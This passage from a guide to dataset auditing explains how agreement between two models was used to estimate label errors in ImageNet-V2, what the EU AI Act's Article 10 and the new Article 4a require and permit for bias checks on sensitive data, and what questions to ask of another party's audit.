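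Volkov and colleagues made such a measurement for GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with text. They chose these two models because the models' errors seemed largely unrelated. When both models gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, that answer still contradicted the human annotators 4.7% of the time, though some of those contradictions may be the annotators' mistakes.

The researchers then used this 4.7% figure to estimate the number of label errors in ImageNet-V2, a newer test set of 10,000 images. The two models agreed with each other on 6,801 images, and their answer contradicted the official label for 11.2% of those. Subtracting the 4.7% left about 6.4%, or at least 436 wrong labels. This estimate assumes that the models make the same mistake equally often in both datasets. Without the human labels for ImageNet, they would have counted about 758 errors.

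Volkov and colleagues also warn that judging labels by whether models agree could entrench the models' biases, which is another reason not to delete flagged images without looking at them.

### What the EU AI Act requires and allows

The European Union will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems that use models trained on data to examine that data for bias. The amended text of the EU AI Act's *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

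Article 10 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A provider can meet some of these requirements by combining datasets. The article does not specify a method, a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so it doesn't require anyone to look at every item. Its duties apply to a company that trains a high-risk system on a dataset, but not to a university group that only publishes the dataset.

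These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emotion recognition. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I.

The regulation also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. EU law gives special protection to information about race or ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other characteristics, but not gender or age. Article 10(5) used to let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. Article 4a replaces it and extends the permission to companies and organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require these additional groups to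 look for bias. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before their duties begin.

Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and all of these conditions hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
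- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

Under these conditions, labelling race for 2,000 photographs is probably easier to justify as strictly necessary than labelling it for 1.3 million. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sending the labels to an outside crowdsourcing platform or an AI company's servers. Deleting the labels makes the audit harder for others to repeat, so the auditor should keep the instructions, the code and the totals for each group. Article 4a does not mention independent auditors who neither provide nor use the system, and they may need another legal basis under data-protection law.

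A dataset's own terms can add further limits. Common Voice's terms forbid any attempt to identify its speakers and any resharing of the dataset. An auditor can still judge whether a voice sounds Scottish, since that doesn't identify anyone, but can't match the voice with a named person's video. This also rules out confirming findings against online profiles, as Hong and colleagues did with résumés. To avoid resharing the data, the auditor should publish totals and descriptions rather than a collection of problematic clips.

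### Questions to ask about someone else's audit

Many audits claim to have checked something without showing how. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) developed 143 questions about dataset documentation and applied them to 114 datasets that include human voices. They distinguish "yes" from "yes with evidence or justification". Even the second answer describes only the documentation, so someone still has to judge whether the dataset is good enough. The same distinction is useful for audits, where the claim "we validated the classifier" can be supported with a table of its error rates and sample sizes for each group.

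A reader could ask these questions:

- What did the auditors compare the dataset with, and does that match the way the reader plans to use it?
- Which release of the dataset did they examine?
- Do the percentages refer to people, images, clips or hours?
- How did the auditors choose the items that people checked? If they checked only flagged items, how do they know what the software missed?
- Could the reviewers see a model's answer before giving their own?
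- Did the auditors measure the model's errors in every group they compared?
- How many associations did they test, and how large did a difference have to be before they reported it?
- If they found no cases of a problem, how many items did someone check for that problem?
- Are the instructions, the model version and the list of sampled items available to someone who wants to repeat the work?
- Which groups, languages or kinds of content did nobody examine?
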